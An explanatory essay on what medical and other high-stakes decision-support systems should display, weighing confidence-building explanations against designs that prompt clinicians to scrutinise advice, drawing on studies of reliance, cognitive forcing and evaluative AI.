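# Building confidence or prompting scrutiny: what decision-support systems should show their users in medicine and other high-stakes work

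## What a decision-support system can show, and what it means to rely on it

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems for diagnosis, lenders for credit scoring, and courts for bail and parole. Designers must choose what users see alongside the recommendation. Confidence-building transparency is information about a system that designers select and simplify so that users understand it well enough to accept its advice. Scrutiny-prompting transparency is information, or a step in the interface, meant to make users check a particular piece of advice before accepting it. The two aims conflict because reassurance can lead users to accept the system's errors, while prompting doubt can lead them to reject correct advice from a system that is usually right.

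### What the screen can hold

*Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool* notes that primary care doctors and nurse practitioners are the first to see many skin complaints. Suppose a man sends his primary care doctor a photograph of a rash. The clinic's system returns "pityriasis rosea", a rash that usually clears up untreated. The doctor knows that he pulled a tick off his leg two weeks ago, but the system has only the photograph. The rash could therefore be a sign of Lyme disease, which needs antibiotics. She has to decide whether to take the system's advice, and what else is on the screen may affect how she decides.

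Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) set up a similar situation for 153 primary care doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. (The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.) Each doctor looked at 12 clinical photographs with no patient history and typed three candidate diagnoses for each. The conditions included pityriasis rosea and Lyme disease.

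Some of the information a designer can show is the same for every patient. This includes a general account of what the system is for, what data it learned from and what information it lacks. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on user trust, repeats a recommendation from work on human-robot teams to include examples of past failures and a record of performance. The general information also includes the system's tested accuracy, meaning its share of right answers on cases where the diagnosis is known, but a single overall figure can mislead. The accuracy of the model that Xu and colleagues built for the doctors' task differed by 5.6 percentage points between light and dark skin, so the average slightly overstated accuracy for one group and understated it for the other.

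Other information changes with the case, and Xu and colleagues compared four versions of it:

- The simplest display gave the prediction with a model confidence score, which is the system's own stated probability that its answer is right. A score of 90 percent is only worth something if answers with that score turn out right about nine times in ten.
- A heat map colored the areas of the photograph that contributed most to the prediction. It shows where the evidence came from and leaves the doctor to work out why it counted.
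- A set of similar cases let the doctor compare the patient's skin with other images.
- A written reason, which a language model composed, connected visible features to the diagnosis in ordinary prose.

The last three are explanations, meaning anything shown with a prediction to give a reason for it. As built for this experiment, they also tend to support the prediction. The similar cases all had the label that the system had just predicted, so our doctor would see several cases of pityriasis rosea and none of Lyme disease. The language model also started from the prediction. In a parallel experiment with lay people, the system wrongly classified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the written explanation linked the mole's features to textbook signs of melanoma, such as one half not matching the other. Of the four displays, only the confidence score had an obvious way to signal doubt.

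An explanation can be part of how a system reaches its diagnosis, rather than something added afterward. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) first predicts whether each of several melanoma characteristics is present, then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It tells the clinician which characteristics it found and outlines the image regions where it found them. If it found only two and the doctor thinks one is absent, she knows that the diagnosis no longer follows, which she could not conclude from a heat map.

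Outside the laboratory, several skin tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved give a prediction and often an explanation, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

### Two purposes of an explanation

Whether an explanation is good depends on what it is for. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, lists several purposes. One is to help developers debug their software, which does not concern the doctor. The two that do are helping users detect mistakes in the system's reasoning, which Reiter calls scrutability, and building trust in its recommendations.

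He argues that users should be able to detect mistakes because they know things the system does not. If a system reads only the medical record, a doctor who looks at the patient may notice a symptom that contradicts the recommendation. The tick bite is the same kind of fact. His argument for trust is more practical. Doctors and engineers are legally and morally liable if a recommendation they accept goes wrong, so a system can help only if they trust it enough to use it.

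An explanation that serves one purpose well may serve the other badly. Reiter gives the example of John, a 67-year-old who has smoked a pack a day for 50 years. A statistical model gives him a 6 percent chance of developing lung cancer within six years. The most faithful explanation lists every input (age, race, smoking, family history, education) and then the result. Reiter thinks most people would do better with a short story saying that John may develop lung cancer because he has smoked heavily for decades, even though nobody in his family has had it. The story is easier to follow, though Reiter concedes that it is not the most accurate description of the model, which does not sort its inputs into good and bad ones. It also leaves out John's age and the 6 percent, so a doctor could not use it to check whether the model had his age right.

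Reiter expects a clear statement of risk to help with both purposes. He also wants explanations to warn users when the data behind an answer are weak, for instance when a patient does not know his family history, or when a model trained on data from Americans is applied to a malnourished woman from Delhi. Such a warning could well earn a careful doctor's trust in the system, but it is meant to make her hesitate over that particular answer.

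Research on explanations has focused mostly on trust. Visser and colleagues point out that an explanation can indicate that a prediction is right or that it is wrong, and that authors who promote explanations as a way of increasing trust consider only the first use. In the melanoma study above, 116 clinicians worked first without the system, then with its diagnoses, and then with both diagnoses and explanations, and the study's title reports gains in trust and confidence. Those are the right outcomes to report if the purpose is to win trust, but a system meant to help clinicians catch errors should be judged by what they did when it was wrong.

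### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is whether the user's final decision follows the system's advice. Either can occur without the other. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept advice from a system she doesn't trust, and a doctor who trusts a system may still overrule it because she is sure of her own judgement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

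Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and *o* is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. Under-reliance, sometimes called disuse, is rejecting correct advice, and *u* is the share of correct advice that the user rejects. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so that both rates are zero.

With these two rates and the system's accuracy, *a*, one can work out how often the user and the system together reach the right answer. Schoeffer and colleagues supply the basis for the calculation: a final decision is correct when the user accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice. For a task with two options, such as melanoma or harmless mole, this gives

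team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

If a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, a user might accept 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The user rejects 8 of the system's 80 correct answers, so under-reliance is 10 percent, and accepts 12 of its 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 60 percent. Team accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, the same as the system's accuracy alone, because the user catches eight errors but also rejects eight correct answers. Human review improves accuracy only when the errors caught outnumber the correct answers rejected. The benefit of skepticism therefore depends on how accurate the system is, since a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and gives more correct answers that the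 user could wrongly reject.

The formula treats a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equally bad. It also assumes that anyone who rejects wrong advice lands on the right answer, which is true only when there are two options. Our doctor could correctly reject pityriasis rosea but then wrongly settle on eczema. For open-ended diagnosis, the formula therefore gives the best the team could do at those acceptance rates.

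A single acceptance rate cannot replace *o* and *u*. The user in the table accepted 84 recommendations. If those had been the 80 right ones and 4 wrong ones, the team would have scored 96. If they had been all 20 wrong ones and 64 right ones, it would have scored 64. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when a system is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, team accuracy can fall anywhere between 33.3 and 100 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the acceptance rate does set one limit. If users accept less than 2*a* − 1 of the advice, or 60 percent for a system that is right 80 percent of the time, the team must do worse than the system alone, even if they reject every wrong recommendation.

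Readers should check which definition of over-reliance a paper uses, because the same user can pass one test and fail another. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) records three tests. Under one, a user's acceptance rate must not exceed the system's accuracy. The user in the table fails this test, accepting 84 percent of the advice from a system that is right 80 percent of the time. Under another, a user fails by accepting wrong advice more often than right advice. The same user passes easily, accepting 60 percent of the wrong advice and 90 percent of the right advice. The third test depends on what the user would have decided unaided, which the table does not contain.

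### Why a trust score is not enough

A trust questionnaire doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because it records how a doctor feels about the system as a whole, and appropriate reliance depends on whether the doctor accepts good advice and rejects bad advice in each case. Two doctors could both give a system six out of seven for trust but use it very differently. One might accept all 100 recommendations and be right 80 times, while the other accepts the 80 right ones, rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and is right 96 times. If a new display raises the average score, doctors may be rejecting less good advice or accepting more bad advice.

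Trust scores do not predict even the total amount of reliance very well. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A designer who looked only at the ratings would overestimate how much users' behavior had changed.

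Visser and colleagues also criticise the scales themselves. Some psychologists treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can be high in both, as in the maxim "trust but verify". That is arguably the attitude one wants in a doctor, but a scale that runs from low trust to high trust cannot record it. Visser and colleagues admit that empirical tests of the two-dimensional view are scarce. Independently of that view, they argue that lowering trust across the board reduces reliance on good and bad advice alike, and that to be protected from wrong advice, users need to be able to spot a reason to reject it.

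### Who decides first

In human-first use (called "sequential" in many papers), the user records a judgment before seeing the system's advice. In AI-first use ("concurrent"), the user sees the advice from the start. Our doctor would either type in her own diagnosis and then see "pityriasis rosea", or open the photograph with "pityriasis rosea" already beside it. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to one order or the other. Because human-first use takes two rounds of decisions, they also had the AI-first group decide a second time, with the advice hidden, to even out the effort.

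The order matters for measurement because only human-first use shows whether advice changed the user's mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a user starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. It draws no conclusion about reliance when the first judgment already matches the advice, since the user may simply have agreed. Over-reliance measured this way can be much lower than the share of wrong advice accepted. In the earlier example, the user accepted wrong advice in 12 of 20 cases, or 60 percent. If the user had already made the same mistake unaided in 9 of the 20 cases and began with the right answer in the other 11, the advice led to a wrong answer in only 3 of those 11, or 27 percent.

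Recording a person's first judgment also allows a fairer benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses that judgment to calculate the best result anyone could reach by combining the person's own prediction with the system's. Researchers can then compare the team's result with the best possible one, and with the results of the person or the system working alone.

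Schoeffer and colleagues object to human-first use because in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the software comes in, and because people who have committed to a first guess may cling to it. Their objection bears on much of the evidence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did; 20 used the human-first order, and 20 tested novices.

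When users see the advice immediately, researchers have to estimate what they would have done without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this with a control group that works unaided. If 40 percent of the control group disagree with a recommendation but only 10 percent of the advised group do, disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate for that case is 75 percent. If everyone in the control group agrees with the system, the advice has no disagreement to reduce, and the method sets acceptance to zero. The rate describes a group, so researchers cannot use it to identify which doctor would have given up a correct diagnosis.

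## The case for building confidence

The argument for transparency that builds confidence starts with the patients who are harmed when doctors ignore a good system. Suppose that primary care doctors on their own name the right skin condition in 75 of 100 cases, and that a system names it in 90. If the doctors ignore the system, 15 more patients in every 100 get a wrong diagnosis than if the doctors had accepted all its answers uncritically. A doctor who accepted the right answers and caught some of the wrong ones would do better still, but she has to be willing to consult the system. The actual harm to patients depends on how often doctors reject correct advice, which researchers have to measure.

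In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviews research on how people explain things to one another. He notes that many AI applications see little use, partly because people do not trust them. He describes the field's working hypothesis as the idea that users will understand a more transparent system better and therefore trust it. As Reiter noted, legal liability gives doctors a further reason to refuse advice they do not trust.

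Doctors who have started using a system may also give it up quickly. People who see an algorithm make a mistake tend to abandon it more readily than they would a person who made the same mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. They asked people whether they wanted to stake money on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts chose it less often, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

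Even a good system will soon make a visible mistake. If a system is right nine times in ten and its errors fall at random, the chance that its first ten answers are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. About two doctors in three will therefore see at least one error in their first ten cases, provided they learn how each case turned out. That is a reason to tell them beforehand how often the system errs and why, so that the first error doesn't come as a shock.

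### What clinicians ask for

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, most of them in intensive care, at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 45 agreed that understanding how a system produces its outputs increases their trust. Only 27 agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Of the 22 who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust in its recommendations.

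The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians, who wanted to know why the hospital was introducing a tool, what data it was based on and how it reached its recommendations. Several remembered earlier software that had arrived with little explanation and no chance to ask questions. The clinicians preferred to learn from "super users", colleagues with extra training who help others on the ward, and most rejected online courses.

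The interviewees then compared mock-ups of an alert that recommends a different intravenous fluid for certain patients with infections. Seven of the 11 preferred a version that gave the reason and a link to the study behind it, and two more wanted a brief message with a link. Ten preferred an alert that let them accept or reject the change to one that had already changed the order and left them to cancel it.

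Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype displayed three patients at low, medium and high risk of viral failure (when treatment stops controlling the virus) and the factors behind a prediction. The staff interpreted the predictions using clinical indicators they already knew. They said their trust was conditional and grew over time, and they wanted predictions they could act on. Because the risk levels were fixed examples, participants could judge whether the display made sense to them but not whether the system was accurate.

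Both studies support the claim that clinicians want explanations more strongly than the claim that they want reassurance. At Emory, 45 of the 57 agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, and Darla and colleagues conclude from the interviews that clinicians want reasons so they can verify the advice. They also warn that the alerts clinicians prefer may not work best, because a busy doctor can miss an optional alert. Their participants were volunteers from one hospital group, and several of the researchers also work on the trial that supplied the alert for the mock-ups.

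### Why people accept simple explanations

People can accept explanations for reasons that have little to do with how likely they are to be true. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) summarizes psychological research showing that people prefer explanations that are simple (they cite few causes), general (they account for many events) and coherent (they fit what people already believe). The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people value simplicity disproportionately, favoring simpler explanations over more probable ones.

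A patient has painful joints and an itchy rash. A single disease might cause both, or he might have both arthritis and eczema. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients has the single disease, 1 in 10 has arthritis and 1 in 20 has eczema, and that each condition always produces its symptoms. If arthritis and eczema occur independently, 1 in 200 patients has both, so he is five times as likely to have both as to have the single disease. Lombrozo's finding suggests that many people would still prefer the single-disease explanation.

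People also rarely expect a complete list of causes. An explainer picks one or two, and the listener fills in the rest. Which causes to pick depends on what the listener is comparing, since "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?" The doctor whose patient had a tick bite wants to know why the system said pityriasis rosea rather than Lyme disease. A designer could answer her in one sentence by explaining that the patient has many small oval patches, while Lyme disease usually produces a single spreading one.

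Miller adds that people find a statistical generalization unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause. That may be why Reiter's story about John, the heavy smoker, is easier to accept than a list of inputs and a 6 percent risk. Miller and colleagues conclude that simpler explanations, which people are more likely to understand and accept, may be more useful when the main goal is to establish trust. A designer with a different goal might need to include details that make an explanation less appealing.

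### From introduction to daily use

Designers can build confidence in four steps, and a sleep medicine study illustrates all four. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave eight professional scorers a system that finds arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea. Finding arousals by hand is slow, and experts often disagree about where they are.

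The process begins by giving new users a simplified account of the system. In the sleep study, scorers watched a 13-minute video, followed an interactive tour and practiced on a recording. A short text explained the displays, noting, for instance, that blue points mark the data that contributed most to a prediction.

Kraft and colleagues used the system's best recording for this practice. The system scored 0.91 on that recording and 0.74 to 0.85 on the four that followed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed arousals more than false alarms. Starting with a strong case may prevent an early loss of trust, but it can also lead users to expect more than the system will later deliver.

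For each prediction, the designer then supplies a short reason in clinical language. The software calculates how much each piece of data contributed, drops the small contributions and presents the rest as signals that a clinician would recognize, such as a change in breathing. The sleep system plotted the ten most important signals and let scorers choose among three levels of detail. It left out data that counted against an arousal, which made the display easier to read but also more likely to persuade. Six of the eight scorers preferred the medium level, two preferred the highest and none chose the lowest.

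The reasons should also agree with known clinical signs. Wu and colleagues built their main graph around measures of the virus in the blood after HIV staff said these were essential. The sleep system matched its users' expectations less well. It relied most on breathing movements and pulse, whereas professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG, the recording of brain activity. Scorers noticed this, and one remarked that the system's data differed greatly from what a human scorer normally looks at.

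A designer who finds such a mismatch can retrain the model to use the expected signs or change only the display. Kraft and colleagues suggest keeping one EEG signal prominent in every explanation. This would show scorers the evidence they need to check a suggestion, but it could also give them the false impression that the system reasons as they do.

In the last step, clinicians decide as usual for a period and compare their decisions with the system's before they depend on it. Scorers in the sleep study did this for two of their recordings, marking them unaided and then revising their marks after seeing the system's suggestions. Over a longer period, clinicians would see the system succeed as well as fail, which should help them avoid overreacting to a single error.

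Darla and colleagues propose introducing AI first for less seriously ill patients, since 43 of their 57 respondents would trust it for a stable patient and only 25 for a critically ill one. They have not tested the plan. But five clinicians who worked through a septic shock case with the researchers doubted that AI was needed for routine early treatment and were more open to it for the complex decisions later.

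### Trust and accuracy in the sleep study

The unexplained version of the sleep system suggested where arousals began and gave no reasons. The explained version added the system's confidence at each moment, the threshold for making a suggestion and the signals behind it. Every scorer used both versions, then rated them from 1 to 10.

| Mean rating | Unexplained | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.3 | 8.8 |
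| Usefulness | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Comfort | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Ease of checking suggestions | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Enjoyment | 7.0 | 9.0 |

The scorers' mean confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4, so on average they trusted the unexplained system less than themselves and the explained one slightly more. All of them had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, and seven of the eight said they would use the system as it was or with minor changes. This is the response an advocate of building confidence would want, but with only eight scorers, the gap between 8.8 and 8.4 could easily be chance. Sessions with explanations also took about twice as long.

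The effect on accuracy depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. Kraft and colleagues first built a consensus from the unaided marks of the eight scorers and of the hospital expert who had originally annotated the recordings. Against this consensus, the scorers averaged an F1 score of 0.57 both alone and after revising their work with the system's help. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to finding real arousals and avoiding false ones. With help, the scorers found more of the consensus arousals (84 percent, up from 69), but a smaller share of their marks were correct (44 percent, down from 51). On average, they could not reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones. This result pools the explained and unexplained versions of the system, so it does not show whether explanations affected this ability.

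When scorers were instead judged against the hospital's own annotations, the kind the system had learned from, their average score rose from 0.42 to 0.56 with help. Measured against the system's own score, they did about 18 percent better with explanations than without. Explanations therefore seem to have brought scorers closer to the system, which is an improvement only if the hospital's annotations were right. Each combination of display and timing also used a different patient recording, so differences between patients could explain part of the gain.

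Kraft and colleagues worry about misplaced trust, particularly because of one scorer who, when asked about trust, wrote "95% correctly marked". Judged by the consensus, this scorer had the lowest F1 score in the group, and 236 of the 311 marks the scorer made after using the system were false. The remark had some basis, since the system had found 96 percent of the consensus arousals, but only 35 percent of its suggestions were consensus arousals. Its designers had tuned it to miss as few arousals as possible and expected humans to remove the false alarms, which this scorer largely failed to do.

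In another session, the same scorer looked only at the places the system had marked, accepted nearly all its suggestions and finished in five minutes. The system gave no explanations in that session, so explanations cannot have been the only source of the scorer's trust.

### Whether a simple account can be honest

The main objection to confidence-building transparency is that a simplification is just as persuasive when the system is wrong, because it can still be general and consistent with what the doctor knows. The sentence about oval patches would sound just as convincing if the patient had Lyme disease, which can produce several patches once the infection spreads. The written explanation that linked a harmless mole to textbook signs of melanoma was convincing in the same way. Whether such explanations actually mislead users has to be tested in experiments.

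Users also cannot easily tell from an explanation whether it describes the system accurately. All eight sleep scorers said they completely understood the explanations. Kraft and colleagues later used a second method to calculate which data had mattered for one randomly chosen arousal. The two methods agreed closely about which signals were important overall, but for most signals they agreed only weakly about when those signals had mattered. An explanation from the second method would have pointed the scorers to different moments in the recording, and they might have found it just as easy to understand.

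Defenders reply that a simplification can be honest if users are also told where the system fails. Kraft and colleagues accept that it is unethical to oversimplify an explanation without telling users, so they offered three levels of detail and explained the difference. The doctor with the rash patient could be told briefly that the system compares the photograph with labeled images, has no information about the patient's history, and should not be used to settle a diagnosis that depends on that history. If it then missed a case of Lyme disease, she would know why and have less reason to doubt its other answers. Knowing the system's limits might therefore make her less prone to algorithm aversion, although none of these studies tested that.

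Honesty can also conflict with what clinicians prefer. Eight of the 11 people who compared mock-ups at Emory preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Darla and colleagues point out that clinicians and patients may reasonably expect to know when a recommendation comes from AI. A doctor who doesn't know an alert comes from AI would also have no reason to recall what she had learned about the system's weaknesses.

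A stated limit helps only if the user can recognize the cases it covers. One sleep scorer was surprised that the system marked arousals while the patient was awake. The introduction could have included a one-sentence warning about this, which scorers could have applied easily because the screen showed a chart of sleep stages. A warning that about a third of the system's suggestions were wrong by the hospital's annotations would have been equally honest, but scorers would not have known which ones were wrong.

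## The case for prompting scrutiny

A doctor who accepts everything a system recommends adds nothing to its accuracy. Her role is to catch its errors, and she often can because she has information the system lacks, such as the patient's tick bite. Designers make errors harder for her to catch when they choose what to display in order to win her agreement. Advocates of scrutiny-prompting transparency want the display to help her find reasons to disagree.

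Giving reasons for each answer may not be enough to prompt scrutiny. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely study each explanation, because analysis takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. An explanation can therefore increase reliance even when it is unsound, because users take its presence as a sign of competence.

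In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe over-reliance as typically unintentional, with people who have limited time and attention accepting output they cannot fully check. Writing about language models, they also warn that people who let software think for them may lose the skill to do so themselves, and with it the ability to judge when to trust the software. A doctor who checks software's diagnoses of rashes might eventually be unable to catch its errors if she stopped diagnosing rashes unaided.

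### Designs that make users think

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think about a case before they can accept the system's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where diagnostic errors often result from bias or from combining information badly rather than from ignorance. Training can warn doctors about these mistakes in advance, but a forcing step makes them stop and think while they are deciding.

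Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing steps on lay people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Buçinca and colleagues expected that people who had committed to an answer would read the AI's explanation to find out why its suggestion differed from theirs. On this reasoning, a doctor who had typed "Lyme disease" would look for the reason the AI suggested "pityriasis rosea".

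Others had to wait 30 seconds while the screen told them that the AI was processing the image. The wait was meant to give them time to form their own hypothesis, which they could then check against the explanation. But a doctor could just as easily spend that time on email. The delay was also artificial, so a hospital that copied it would be misleading its staff. A message asking them to think of a diagnosis first might work just as well.

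A third group saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues call this a light form of forcing, on the theory that people who ask for advice will pay attention to it. It also avoids the resistance people can show when advice they didn't ask for contradicts their first idea. But a doctor who is confident and wrong may never click.

Partial explanations leave the user to finish the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in short texts. They saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. For the rash, a partial explanation might say "pityriasis rosea: consider the number and shape of the patches." The doctor then has to look at the patches and recall which diseases produce them, and she may notice that the patches do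 not settle the diagnosis. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested a more demanding version in 2022, which showed the explanation and hid the recommendation.

Designers can also display a system's weaknesses, so that users know which answers to check. Buçinca and colleagues showed one group the AI's confidence in its suggestion only when that confidence was low. They did not class this as cognitive forcing, presumably because users could read the warning and carry on. Users may also take the absence of a warning as a guarantee that the answer is right, even though a system can be wrong when its confidence is high.

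A warning is more useful if it gives the source of the uncertainty. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) separates uncertainty in the model from uncertainty in the evidence. If a photograph of the patient's skin is blurred, the doctor can take another. If the model has learned from few patients with similar skin, a better photograph will not help much, and she should rely more on her own examination. Such warnings need trustworthy estimates of uncertainty, which Ibrahim and colleagues say current language models cannot reliably produce.

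The last kind of design puts questions to the user. Doctors already use checklists, diagnostic time-outs (pauses to reconsider before acting) and requests to rule out an alternative. Before accepting "pityriasis rosea", the doctor might have to answer "What else could this be, and what would you expect to find if it were?" The question is meant to make her look for evidence of a competing diagnosis. Miller suggests a version in which the doctor picks out the evidence she thinks supports a diagnosis, and the software then highlights other evidence that counts strongly against it.

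### Evaluative AI

Miller thinks cognitive forcing does not go far enough. He compares decision-support systems to two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks a system that uses cognitive forcing is still like Bluster, because it hides or delays its recommendation but still gives users one answer and the argument for it.

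He wants systems to be more like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI. The system can narrow the options, but it does not have to recommend one. The user picks an option to explore, and the system gives evidence for and against it. The user can do this for as many options as she likes, including ones the system rates as unlikely.

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, call the usual alternative to prompting scrutiny "recommend and defend". The system names an answer, then explains why it is right and why the others are wrong. A doctor who is not convinced gets little further help. If she asks "why not Lyme disease?", she gets the evidence against Lyme disease but not the evidence for it.

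Miller's argument draws on research into how experts make decisions. They use intuition to find a few likely explanations and then test each against the evidence. A conventional explanation of the software's output interrupts this process because the doctor has to make sense of that output as well as the patient's symptoms. Evaluative AI is meant to keep the doctor's attention on the symptoms.

It also gives her the evidence against her favored diagnosis, which she might not look for herself. Miller cites J. W. Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anesthesiologists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore objects to designs that try to override intuition. Buçinca and colleagues agree that intuition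 is part of expertise, but they designed their forcing steps to interrupt it.

Miller's mock-up for diagnosing skin cancer starts with seven possible conditions and highlights three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees four points in its favor: the lesion is on the back, has a typical color, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds. She also sees three points against it: the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed color. A display designed to justify that diagnosis would probably leave out the points against it, which a doctor worried about melanoma would want to know. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that finds evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses in an image.

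### One rash on two displays

The rash case shows what each approach gives the doctor. Suppose the patient has either pityriasis rosea or Lyme disease, and pityriasis rosea is twice as common among patients like him. Suppose also that many small oval patches are ten times as likely with pityriasis rosea as with Lyme disease. The odds of pityriasis rosea are then 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

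A recommending display would show "pityriasis rosea, 95 percent" and might add similar photographs and a sentence about oval patches. All of this is accurate, given the system's information. The doctor may still think of the tick bite, but nothing on the screen prompts her to, or helps her judge whether the bite is stronger evidence than the patches.

An evaluative display would list both diseases without recommending either. She would select Lyme disease because of the bite and see that the patches count strongly against it. She would also see that the display contains nothing about the patient's history, so she would have to add the bite herself.

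Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an evaluative display on a measure called the weight of evidence, which makes this addition possible:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature, given the diagnosis) ÷ P(feature, given any other diagnosis)]

The weight is positive when a feature supports the diagnosis, negative when it counts against it and zero when it makes no difference. If the features are independent of one another for each diagnosis, their weights can simply be added to the logarithm of the starting odds. Suppose that a recent tick bite is 30 times as likely in a patient with Lyme disease as in one with pityriasis rosea. With logarithms to base 10, the sum for Lyme disease is:

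| | Odds or likelihood ratio for Lyme disease | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1/2 | −0.30 |
| Many small oval patches | 1/10 | −1.00 |
| Recent tick bite | 30 | +1.48 |
| Total | 1.5 | +0.18 |

The odds are now 3 to 2 in favor of Lyme disease, a probability of 60 percent. A doctor good at probability could have reached the same figure from the recommending display by starting at 95 percent and adjusting for the bite. The evaluative display makes her more likely to try, because it shows her the evidence to weigh the bite against. She would not need logarithms either, because the display could use the seven-grade scale that Le and colleagues describe, which runs from "decisive against" to "decisive in favor".

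A clinician can also ignore evidence she considers irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a skin image, which she should disregard even if the model weighs it heavily.

Without the tick bite, the evaluative display would have helped her less, because it would have given her two candidates and no recommendation even though one was 20 times as likely as the other.

Evidence can mislead people as much as a recommendation can. Le and colleagues asked lay people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

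### A trial in a children's clinic

Sporsem and colleagues followed a team in Norway for 18 months as it developed software to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one or two, and they rely heavily on what one of them called a gut feeling. The developers had tried standard methods of explaining the model, but these didn't satisfy the clinicians. When the developers then asked what explanations they would need, the clinicians couldn't say. So the team decided to show them only the risk score and see what they asked.

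Three clinicians used the system with nine infants. They saw each score only after deciding what to do next for the child, to limit the system's effect on treatment. The first score was 1 percent, which matched their own view, and they barely reacted. The second infant showed some slightly worrying signs, but the score was again 1 percent. A specialist in cerebral palsy then asked whether she could see what in the video the score was based on.

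The developers found a way to answer her by watching the clinicians settle a disagreement about another child. One clinician had noticed signs of cerebral palsy and replayed the same ten seconds of video until her two colleagues saw them too. The developers therefore added a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the high-scoring parts and judge for themselves.

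The third infant's overall risk score was 8 percent, but the score was higher for the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist. This can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs, so they had a reason to discount the higher score.

The system put the eighth infant's risk at 76 percent, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. The specialist first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

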